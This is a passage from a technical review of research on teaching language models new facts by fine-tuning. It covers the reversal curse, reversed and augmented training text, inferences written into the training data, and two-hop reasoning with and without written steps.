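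In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) applied several of these ideas to the 178 official clinical guidelines of Brazil's public health system. They used language models to turn the guidelines into paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles and question-answer pairs, then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them. The table shows the model's accuracy on open-ended questions about guidelines that had no question-answer pairs in the training data.

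| Training text | One generator | Four generators |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 52.4% | 73.0% |
| Articles | 60.9% | 76.9% |
| Paraphrases and articles | 65.4% | 83.8% |
| Paraphrases, articles and questions | 66.3% | 86.3% |

Articles did better than the same number of paraphrases. This doesn't contradict the Gemini results, because here articles were compared with rewrites of whole guidelines, not with short questions. Combining formats helped further, but each format also added documents. The large gain from using four generators has the same problem, because it came with four times as many documents. With any one of the four generators writing in all three formats, the model's score rose from 27.9 per cent before training to between 64.0 and 67.4 per cent.

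The trained model did better on these questions than much larger models answering from memory, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 80.0 per cent. The trained model was less good at spotting errors. In a test of true and false statements, where the false ones changed a detail such as a dose, it was right 71.1 per cent of the time, up from 59.4 per cent before training. Reinforcement learning on similar statements raised this to 83.9 per cent.

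Lookup was a strong alternative to training. With the better of two search methods for each test, the untrained model scored 86.7 per cent on the open-ended questions and 90.0 per cent on the true-or-false statements. Combining training with lookup raised the open-ended score to 94.8 per cent but lowered the true-or-false score to 73.9 per cent, apparently because the model sometimes answered from what it had learned in training instead of from the retrieved text. After reinforcement learning, the true-or-false score rose to 95.3 per cent.

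## Facts asked for in the reverse direction

If a model is trained on a hundred paraphrases of "Ilsa Brenn is the mayor of Torvik" and her name comes first in all of them, it will probably still fail to answer "Who is the mayor of Torvik?" Varied wording makes a fact easier to retrieve when the prompt gives the part that came first in training. Retrieving the fact from the other part generally requires training text in which the order varies too.

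### The original experiments

For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrity names and descriptions, then paired them at random. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 facts about other people with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The training set also included 30 facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The table shows the largest model's accuracy on new prompts.

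| Order in training | Same order | Reverse order | Reverse order, statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50 per cent is partly due to exact-match scoring, since a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The last column comes from a separate test whose prompt contained the statement and three worked examples of reversal. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96 per cent. The models could therefore reverse a statement in the prompt but not one they had learned in training.

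To check for partial learning, the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. In one run of the largest model, the average log probability was −10.5 for the correct name and −10.3 for the random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes. More paraphrases didn't help either. With 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each, the smallest model gave 99.9 per cent of the names correctly in the trained order and none of the descriptions in reverse.

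The same thing happened with instructions. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" later gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time. When the instructions put the answer before the question, accuracy was below 7 per cent.

Reversing facts should help a model predict text, even if it does not learn to draw conclusions, because people often state a fact in both orders, sometimes within one document. After a text states that Daphne Barrington directed a film, a later sentence that starts with the film and ends with her name becomes more likely. Berglund and colleagues argue that a good predictor of text would learn this pattern, and that these models did not.

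### Why next-token training works in one direction

Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. The loss doesn't reward the model for producing A after B, because B never comes first. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update might add information about B to the model's representation of A, but not information about A to its representation of B. They call the update "myopic" because it doesn't depend on questions that might come later.

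Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove a version of this for very simple networks. In the simplest, a text is just two tokens, and the score for token *y* after token *x* is one entry, Θ(*x*, *y*), in a table of weights. The softmax function turns the scores in row *x* into probabilities. A training step on "A, B" with learning rate η then changes row A as follows:

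- Θ(A, B) rises by η × (1 − *P*(B | A)).
- Every other entry Θ(A, *v*) falls by η × *P*(*v* | A).

Row B does not change, and the reverse question depends only on row B. Training can therefore bring *P*(B | A) as close to 1 as desired while *P*(A | B) stays at its initial value.

The researchers prove the same for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences made of an entity, a relation and another entity. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero and that each entity is a single token with a separate representation. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction, but in reverse it never exceeds 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This holds even if the training set includes many other pairs in both directions.

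Real models don't satisfy these assumptions. Names usually span several tokens, and the weights that link A to B partly overlap with those that link B to A. So the researchers also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one direction. It learned the training text almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the missing directions.

The researchers point out that if a loss always strengthened both directions, a model trained on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid statement, so a fair test has to define the inverse relation first.

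### Word order or meaning

A model might also fail because it doesn't know how a relation and its inverse are connected, for example that a man is his son's father. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this cause from the effect of order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. The text described most families using both relations ("A is the father of B", "B is the son of A"), but described the test families using only the first kind of sentence.

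Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the answer still comes after A, as it did in training. The models got more than 95 per cent of such questions right under good training conditions. They were far less accurate on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which use the same relation as the training sentence but reverse the order of the names. The same gap appeared with symmetric relations such as friendship, which need no inverse.

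For facts about people's jobs, the training text used both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and the gap almost disappeared. Order is therefore the likely cause of the gap, at least in small models trained from scratch. The researchers did not run the comparison on pre-trained models.

### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on its text both forwards and backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues did this automatically in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), so nobody had to identify the facts in a text or write new sentences about them.

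Simple word reversal turns the sentence about the mayor into "Torvik of mayor the is Brenn Ilsa". A second method uses a program to recognise names and keeps their words in order, which gives "Torvik of mayor the is Ilsa Brenn". A third cuts the text at random into segments of up to 25 tokens, with different cuts on every pass, and reverses the order of the segments but not the words within them. In all three methods, the model also trains on the original text.

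The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on invented celebrities and tested it with ordinary prompts.

| Fine-tuning text | Name, when trained name first | Description, when trained description first |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed text, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed text, random segments intact | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy in the original direction hardly changed. The middle row shows that the gain depends closely on what the reversal leaves intact. When the reversed text kept names intact but scrambled descriptions, the model learned to produce names but not descriptions.

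With the same method, a small model trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies named a person from all six attributes 99 per cent of the time, up from zero. It still never named the person when given only the birth date. A reversed biography puts the name after all the attributes, so it has the same problem as a fixed biography, except that the name is now the answer.

Training on reversed text also helped somewhat in pre-training. Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with one trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. When given a parent's name and asked for the celebrity child, the model trained in both directions answered correctly within ten attempts 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for the other model. Both scores are low, but the model trained in both directions had half as much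 distinct text to learn from.

### Supplying the answer or generalising

Reversed text contains the answer to the reverse question. For example, the ungrammatical sentence "Torvik of mayor the is Ilsa Brenn" trains the model to produce the mayor's name after the town's, as the test requires. On this view, the model has learned a second fact rather than generalised from the first.

Most of the evidence supports this objection, though one of Golovneva and colleagues' artificial tasks shows a little transfer. When names consisted of two code words, simple word reversal brought accuracy to 95.8 per cent, although the model had to put the reversed words of each name back in order. But accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent for three-word names and 2.0 per cent for five-word names.

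The objection also applies to masked fine-tuning, which worked well without paraphrases. When the prompt hides A but shows B, the model practises predicting A from B. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested how much of the method's success depends on this practice. They compared ordinary and masked fine-tuning of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and gave it many other facts in both directions. Ordinary fine-tuning left reversal accuracy near zero. Masked fine-tuning raised it to 45.0 per cent on invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent on comparisons between nonsense objects. When the researchers masked other parts of the sentence but never A, accuracy fell to zero on both.

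Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the masked models had stored each fact once, in a form they could retrieve in either direction. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In the masked version of Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reverse from pairs of unrelated facts. They conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. The distance analysis used only 20 facts, and the probe could detect only linear structure, but the masking result doesn't depend on either.

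This limitation matters little to a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a fixed set of documents, because a program can add reversed versions of them to the training text. But this doesn't give the model a general ability to reverse new facts, so each new document must be reversed too.

One recent result goes against the view that the reverse order has to appear in training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100 randomly paired couples. Three kinds of question and answer described each couple:

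- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (The training set repeated this six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The name Alice never comes after the name Bob in these texts, but the model still answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly almost half the time, compared with about zero after training on the husbands alone. Results were similar for parents and children.

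This seems to happen because the model treats "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as two subjects with something in common, since both have the name Bob. It has learned that the wife of the first is Alice and extends this to the second. Similarly, a model that has learned that two people live in Japan, and that one of them speaks Japanese, may infer that the other does too.

This is real generalisation, but it is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were one-token numbers and about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. Replacing the second kind of question with "The name of Alice is? Alice" removed the effect. The successful training text also includes a statement like "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" for every couple, so whoever writes it has to know each relation's inverse.

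### Multiple choice and current models

Models do much better on reverse questions when they can choose from a list of answers. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data. The table gives the range of the models' scores. The score for a free answer is the share of the correct answer's words that it contains. On multiple choice, guessing would score 25 per cent.

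| Order in training | Question gives | Free answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row looks like successful reversal. The last row is stranger, because the models could name a person from a description but could not pick that name from four options.

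Lin, Fu and colleagues explain both results by the models' tendency to start from names. Given a description and four names, a model that learned the facts name first can recall what each person is known for and choose the match without working backwards. A model that learned the facts description first can't recall the descriptions from the names. Simple association between a name and a description can't account for the difference, because the two appear together in both training sets. When the researchers asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70 to 100 per cent of cases.

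The tendency was hard to remove with training. Multiple-choice scores on the description-first facts stayed at chance when training was extended from 3 passes to 20. Practice on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved only the answers about those people. Above-chance reversal scores on tests that offer answer options therefore need careful interpretation, including those that Lampinen and colleagues report for facts that belong to a larger connected set.

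On real facts, the gap between directions is smaller in newer models. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts each. In 2026, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, and 12 did worse in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the article, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Rephrasing the article's wording in the question, rather than keeping close to it, made no significant difference.

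These two tests used different facts, so they don't measure progress directly. They also don't show what a model learns from seeing a fact in only one order, because the facts are real and the training text may state them in both. The near-zero result for Gemma 3 is better evidence of what a model learns from one order, though it comes from a fairly small model.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But the models could have started from each option and recalled the fact in the forward direction, as the fine-tuned chat models apparently did. A model that reasons before answering can do something similar without being given options, by thinking of candidates and checking each one. With reasoning, GPT-5's gap between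 direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

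## Writing inferences into the training text, compared with giving the facts in the prompt

The GPT-3 models that could not reverse facts they had learned in training could reverse them almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues used this difference to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model draw conclusions from the training documents in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text worked much better than fine-tuning on the original documents, and often better than putting the documents in the prompt.

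### The datasets and the three methods

The experiments use four sets of facts. The first covers the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments and has 3,600 training examples. Given a description, the model has to pick the right name over three wrong ones.

The second has 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each appears ten times, after a randomly chosen opening such as "Did you know that". The test is to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".

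The third has 69 syllogisms. One training example reads "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test mentions only yomp and troff and scores six statements about them, which use "all", "some" or "no" in either direction. The expected answer is "All troff are yomp".

The last and largest is the hierarchy of animals and objects with nonsense names. It has 110 categories, each with one to six properties of its own plus those it inherits from the categories above it. Lampinen and colleagues spread these facts over 2,200 short articles of 4 to 20 sentences, in varied styles, with some question-answer pairs mixed in. Every fact that a test question depends on appears in at least one article.

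The researchers gave this material to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, in three ways: they fine-tuned it on the documents, put the documents in its prompt, or fine-tuned it on the documents plus the added inferences. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents, because many facts recur and the model became less accurate as the prompt grew. They calculated all scores from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which were not listed in the prompt.

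### From two facts to new training text

Lampinen and colleagues generated the added text with two kinds of prompt. The local prompt contains a single sentence and an instruction to reword it and write anything else that follows from it alone. One of its worked examples starts from "trillips are taller than zax" and concludes, among other things, that zax are shorter than trillips. Local augmentation therefore mixes paraphrases with reversals.

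The global prompt contains the whole training set, followed by one target document. The model must reason through the consequences of the target document in light of all the others and state them as explicitly as possible, in the format of the source documents. This produces a longer written trace that links the target to facts in the other documents.

The hierarchy's nonsense words can illustrate the process. "Gruds" are dogs, "abmes" are mammals and "rony" means warm-blooded. The generated sentences below are made-up examples.

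1. One article contains the sentence "Gruds are a type of abmes." Another contains "Abmes are rony."
2. From the first sentence, the local prompt yields "Abmes include gruds."
3. From the first article and all the others, the global prompt yields "Gruds are a type of abmes. Abmes are rony. Therefore, gruds are rony."
4. A program cuts the generated text into single sentences and adds each to the training set as a separate example.

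At test time, the model has to give "gruds are rony" a higher probability than statements such as "gruds are zept", where "zept" is true of another category. The correct statement is in the enlarged training set but not in the set used for plain fine-tuning.

### What each method achieved

Lampinen and colleagues present their results as bar charts, which the table summarises in words.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Documents in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
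|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near the maximum | Similarly high |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Weakest | Somewhat better | Best |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best overall |
| Hierarchy, reworded facts | Weakest | Somewhat better | Better than plain fine-tuning |
| Hierarchy, reversals | Above chance | Much better | Much better |
| Hierarchy, syllogisms | Weakest | Much better | Much better |
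| Hierarchy, held-out categories | Poor | Barely better | Still difficult |

Plain fine-tuning scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on the celebrities. The training set also described other celebrities in both orders, so their names sometimes came after a description. The fine-tuned model had learned which names tend to end a sentence, so it always preferred one of these other celebrities' names, whatever the description was.

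Two of the above-chance results for plain fine-tuning may reflect association more than logic. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model might assign a high probability to "All X include Z" because training has linked the words. This gives the right answer for some syllogisms and the wrong one for most others. In the hierarchy, a model can reach a reversal indirectly through other facts, for example by getting from eagles to birds through their wings.

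The held-out categories lack most of this support, because the training text gives only one fact about each, its parent category. The test covers everything that follows from that fact. Putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped. This is surprising because the task is simple logic, but the model has to find one sentence about a nonsense word in a very long prompt and connect it to others. The random sampling of documents may also have removed that sentence, in which case the prompt did worse than it would have with the full set.

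### Splitting documents into sentences

The last step, splitting the documents into sentences, made a considerable difference. Lampinen and colleagues tried two methods. Independent splitting turns a document of *n* sentences into *n* separate examples. Cumulative splitting also makes *n* examples, but the *i*th contains the first *i* sentences. The main experiments use independent splitting.

On the hierarchy, splitting the articles consistently helped when the training set included augmented text, even after the researchers accounted for the amount of data and the number of training steps. Without augmentation, splitting sometimes made the results worse, so they left the articles whole in the plain fine-tuning runs to get the best results from that method.

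Their explanation is that a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text already makes probable. If one example contains "Gruds are a type of abmes" and then "Abmes include gruds", the model can work out the end of the second sentence from the first, which is still in its context. If the second sentence stands alone, the model can predict it only from what it has stored. In the biography experiments, a neighbouring fact similarly made the name unnecessary, but here the neighbouring sentence restates the same fact.

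### Why training sometimes beats the prompt

Fine-tuning on text derived from the documents can beat giving the model the documents themselves in the prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the prompt holds examples drawn independently from the same task as the question. If all the examples fit in the prompt and the model retains them, the advantage of fine-tuning can't exceed what the prompted model loses by failing to use the information it has. Articles about gruds and abmes aren't independent examples of one task, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but it suggests that a model given the articles in its prompt may do worse because it doesn't fully use them.

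When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did much worse with the documents in the prompt. Unfamiliar words in a long prompt are evidently hard for the model to use, and three of the four datasets consist of such words. Fine-tuning may make the words more familiar, which would favour the augmented model for a reason unrelated to inference. With the ordinary names in the original celebrity data, augmented training and putting the documents in the prompt worked about equally well.

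Model size also matters. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the documents in the prompt did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, but augmented training still helped.

When the documents are in the prompt, the model has to find the relevant facts and combine them while scoring an answer, without writing out any steps. Augmentation does this in writing beforehand, one document at a time. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, which tests models on invented networks of facts, reports that accuracy with the facts in the prompt falls as questions require more steps. Augmentation should therefore have the largest advantage when a question needs several facts and the model must answer without writing out its reasoning.

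*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) reports that methods that store knowledge in a model's weights, including its own, generally perform worse than in-context learning, where the document is given in the prompt. Its method trains a second network to read a document and directly produce a small correction to the model's weights, so nobody has to generate training text or fine-tune the model on it. This method did better than the slower one it imitates when the slower one could use only a limited number of generated questions.

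### Paraphrases, implications and self-made questions

Local augmentation combined rewordings with inferences, so its success doesn't show which of them matters. In 2025, another group of researchers tested the two separately, using invented but plausible news. They wrote 75 short items, mostly by hand, 15 each on mathematics, coding, scientific discoveries, record holders and world events. One defines the "sumgit transform" of a function *f* as *g*(*n*) = log(*f*(1) + … + *f*(*n*)). Another is about a new virus, Salmokiller, that makes raw chicken safe to eat. Each item has five multiple-choice questions with four options each, and answering them requires understanding what follows from the news.

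The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In plain fine-tuning, the models learned to produce the news item in response to requests such as "Tell me more about" its topic. They did much worse after this training than with the item in the prompt, and the smaller models often did best before any training. After four passes through the training data, accuracy had almost always fallen to zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models had presumably stopped answering in the required form, so these final scores are a poor measure of what they knew. The researchers used the best version from each run in their comparisons.

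They then had each model generate its own training text with the news item in its prompt. The text took one of three forms, which were paraphrases, paragraphs about the item's implications, or questions and answers. For the questions and answers, the model first wrote questions about the item. In a separate conversation, it answered them with the item in its prompt, under instructions to reason first and not to mention the item as a source. The training data kept the question and the reasoned answer but left out the news. Each form had 1,024 generated exchanges per item.

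Training on questions the models wrote themselves consistently worked best and largely preserved their general abilities. But matching or beating the results of giving the facts in the prompt remained difficult, especially outside mathematics and coding.

Paraphrases and implications may have done less well partly because the generated texts contained little that would help with a question that has one right answer. A paraphrase of the sumgit definition can change only a few words around the formula. The paragraph on its implications says that the transform could be useful in analysing algorithms and processing signals, which is vague enough to fit many formulas. For Salmokiller, a model wrote about the poultry trade, hospital admissions and microbes in the soil. By contrast, writing and answering a specific question makes the model work out a specific consequence.

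Training on questions also had the advantage of matching the test format. At test time, the models were given a question and told to reason before choosing an option. The self-made answers had the same structure, while the paraphrases and implications were replies to requests for information. Training on questions may therefore have taught the models to recall the news in writing before answering, as well as to store it in a more useful form.

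A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows how such an effect can arise. They invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on taking a derivative. For example, it turns 35 to the power *x* into *x* to the power 35. Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each answer began with a note classifying the expression, for instance as an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric one. The model then wrote such notes itself when tested. Putting the note after the answer did not bring the same improvement. The researchers conclude that the note may have worked mainly as a chain of thought at test time, although a note after the answer may also be less useful for training. They describe these results as preliminary.

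The news experiments also provide stronger evidence that visible context can prevent learning. When the researchers placed the original item before each paraphrase or question during training, models of every size learned almost nothing from any of the three forms. This effect, which they call contextual shadowing, fits Lampinen and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of splitting, because a model with the news in its context can predict the text that follows without storing the news in its weights. Masked fine-tuning failed in the same way when nothing in the document was masked.

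### Text that implies a fact without stating it

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu reported that their models learned new facts in a more usable form from text that only implied them than from text that stated them. This looks like the opposite of the results so far, in which making things explicit helped.

The experiment used 20 invented countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. One training set stated each fact in about ten wordings. The other presented the capital only among other cities, using three templates. The first template is a passage that gives each of four cities a colour, with Copperton in green, and ends with "The capital city of Andoria is colored in green." The second and third are multiple-choice questions with four cities as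 options, followed by the letter of the correct answer.

The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each prompt included five worked examples of the type of question, and the models answered without a chain of thought.

| Test | Facts stated | Facts implied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparing the animals of two cities | 65.0% | 84.0% |
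| Two-hop question (country to animal) | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The comparison questions, such as which of two cities' famous animals runs faster, have only two possible answers, so 65 per cent is not far above guessing. The researchers also gave a multiple-choice test, but they point out that a high score on it means little after training on multiple-choice questions. The gap remained in a larger model, Llama with 70 billion parameters, which correctly answered 35.0 per cent of two-hop questions after training on stated facts and 91.2 per cent after training on implied ones.

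Several of the plain sentences put the capital first ("Copperton is the capital of Andoria"), so the stated text included both orders. The model still failed the reverse questions almost half the time. Varying the order of a fact therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can retrieve it in both directions.

The loss helps to explain why the passage about colours works. By the end of the last sentence, the passage has already paired four cities with four colours. A model that hasn't learned Andoria's capital can do no better than give each colour a probability of one in four, for a loss of about 1.39. To reduce this loss, it has to connect Andoria with Copperton and then find Copperton's colour in the passage. Memorising "green" doesn't help with other passages, because the colours are assigned at random each time. With "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", the model can bring the loss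 close to its minimum just by linking the words.

Zhang and colleagues found direct signs of such a link. After training on stated facts, the models gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After training on implied facts, they gave it a clearly lower probability when the prompt included "not".

They also improved the results without changing the text. After training a model on stated facts, they reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original values and trained it again on the same sentences. Two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent when they trained only the lower third of the layers from the start. The researchers argue that simple word associations form mainly in the middle layers and reduce the loss, which leaves little pressure to learn the fact in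 a more usable form in the lower layers, and that resetting the upper layers restores this pressure.

The advantage of implied text was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combine several facts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 27.4 per cent before training, 61.3 after training on plain statements and 74.6 after training on implied facts. Accuracy on single facts was about 98 per cent with both kinds of text.

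### Whether the two results conflict

The results are mostly compatible because the texts leave different things implicit. Zhang and colleagues' text omits the basic fact, but each passage contains everything the model needs to work it out. Lampinen and colleagues' original documents omit a conclusion whose premises are in different documents, and nothing in plain fine-tuning requires the model to bring those premises together. The passage about Andoria gives the model practice in using a fact, while separate articles about gruds and abmes do not.

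Zhang and colleagues' text also nearly states the facts, rather than just implying them. For example, a question about Andoria's capital lists Copperton as option C and then gives C as the answer. The important difference from a plain sentence seems to be that the token the model has to predict changes from one example to the next, and only the fact determines which token is right. The self-generated questions about the news may have worked partly for this reason.

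The conclusions that Lampinen and colleagues' method adds to the training text are plain statements, such as "gruds are rony". If plain statements produce only word associations, a model should learn these conclusions only as word associations too. Their results don't rule this out, because the tests compare the probabilities of short statements, which a model could pass using word associations. Zhang and colleagues' models also scored 100 per cent on direct questions after training on stated facts. To settle this, an experiment could write the same inferred conclusions both as plain sentences and as puzzles, then test the models on questions that build on those conclusions.

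### Whether augmentation gives away the answers

The main objection to reversed training text, that it puts the test answers into the training set, also applies to inference augmentation. The generator inferred that gruds are rony, and the fine-tuned model only had to recall it. The objection is hard to avoid for the reversal tests, because the local prompt's worked example turns "taller than" into "shorter than", the same kind of inference that the nonsense comparisons test.

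Lampinen and colleagues don't dispute that the added text makes the answers explicit, but they reply that the training documents already contained the conclusions and that computation can make such information more accessible without adding any. The generator worked from the training documents and did not need the test questions. On this view, augmentation is a legitimate way to use computing power during training so that the model needs less later. As with reversed text, this is a good defence when the set of documents is fixed, but it doesn't show that fine-tuned models have become better at drawing conclusions from what they learn.

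Some evidence suggests that the benefit goes beyond memorised answers. In a separate comparison on the hierarchy, Lampinen and colleagues tested each form of augmentation alone, and every form improved the results, including local augmentation, whose prompt contains one sentence at a time. Local augmentation could produce "Abmes include gruds", but it could not combine that sentence with a fact from another article to conclude that gruds are rony. If it improved the syllogism score, it must have made the separate facts easier to use. The gain may be overstated, though, because the comparison also split the unaugmented articles into sentences, which sometimes lowers the score from training on them. Global augmentation was generally the best single form, but not by much.

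The number of possible inferences limits how far the method can replace reasoning. The 2,200 articles in the hierarchy form about 2.4 million pairs, and some conclusions need facts from three or more articles. The global prompt avoids going through the pairs one by one, but it relies on the generator to find the useful connections in a long context, which is where the model failed on held-out categories. The fine-tuned model has to draw any conclusion the generator misses, and training on the added text does not seem to teach it how. Chaudhry and colleagues later found that the gains from augmenting one dataset did not carry over to a second, unaugmented one.

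## Combining two learned facts with and without written steps

If the training text doesn't state a conclusion, a fine-tuned model has to work it out when asked. It usually succeeds if it writes down the intermediate step, but often fails if it has to answer immediately. The clearest evidence comes from Balesni and colleagues, who taught four models invented marriages and birthplaces. The models could give the birthplace of a person's spouse if they named the spouse first, but otherwise did no better than chance.

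### The experiment with invented couples

The facts came in 693 triplets of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. Each triplet can produce four kinds of training example: a question about each of the two facts, and the two-hop question answered with or without written steps. The training set included all four kinds for 450 triplets, so that the models could learn how to combine two facts. For the other 243, it included only the single-fact questions, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Templates supplied 30 wordings of every example, for a total of 68,580.

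The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions with a chain of thought, though GPT-4o oddly did worse than GPT-4o mini. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was at chance. The researchers could also measure the loss for Llama and Qwen. Throughout training, it was nearly the same for the right city as for a city taken from another question, so these two models hadn't begun to favour the right answer.

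The single-fact test reused questions from the training set, so on its own it shows little more than recitation. The answers with written steps are better evidence that the models could use the facts they had learned, because a model had to retrieve Hay's birthplace while answering a question it had never seen. Training on thirty wordings per fact was enough for the models to do this, but not enough for them to combine two facts without writing out the steps.

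### Two repairs that failed

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the result of a lookup in layer 20 comes too late for a lookup in layer 10. If a model stores Russ's marriage in a later layer than Hay's birthplace, it can't use the marriage to look up the birthplace. Layer order can't be the whole problem, because random placement would put about half of the pairs in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50 per cent.

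Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama in stages. They trained it on the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, then on the two-hop examples while updating all layers. They ran this cycle twice. The loss on direct two-hop answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at single facts and at written reasoning, so this was not a very clean test.

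They also tried to supervise the middle item. An extra loss term rewarded the model if its hidden state in layer 10, at the last token of the phrase describing the spouse, encoded "Hay". In one version, the model's output layer had to decode the hidden state as that name. In the other, the hidden state had to resemble the vector for "Hay" when the name appears in a prompt. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, apparently because it had memorised a name for each training question instead of learning to look up the spouse. Neither version rewarded the model for then using the name to find the city.

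### Where models did combine the facts

Llama answered some of the held-out questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document ("Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing."). Adding remarks about the couple's heights and climbing trips between the two sentences did little harm. Inserting facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and inserting facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers.

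Balesni and colleagues suggest that this success may not involve two lookups. When the model learns to predict "Showing", the name "Russ" is still in its context, so training can link the two directly. If so, the model learns the combined fact during training, much as it does with inference augmentation.

Llama also combined two facts without fine-tuning when both were in the prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other triplets. In this setting, the model can attend to both sentences and does not need to retrieve either fact from its weights.

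In the first version of *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) took these results to mean that language models lack a general ability to reason in several steps without writing the steps out. The 2025 revision has a new title and a more cautious conclusion, following one further experiment in which only the first fact was invented. For example, they taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language or when it came out. They built 17 such datasets of about 20 facts each, with 63 types of question.

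Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions directly. Since it didn't know a third of the real facts, it could not have scored much above 65 per cent. Accuracy varied a lot with the type of question, but the loss on the correct answers was well below the loss on shuffled ones.

In this experiment, Llama trained on a single wording of each new fact, repeated 20 times at a low learning rate. It partly succeeded, while the experiment with thirty wordings per fact failed completely. The researchers found that paraphrases, the number of passes and the learning rate could not explain the difference.

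### Steps in training and steps at test time

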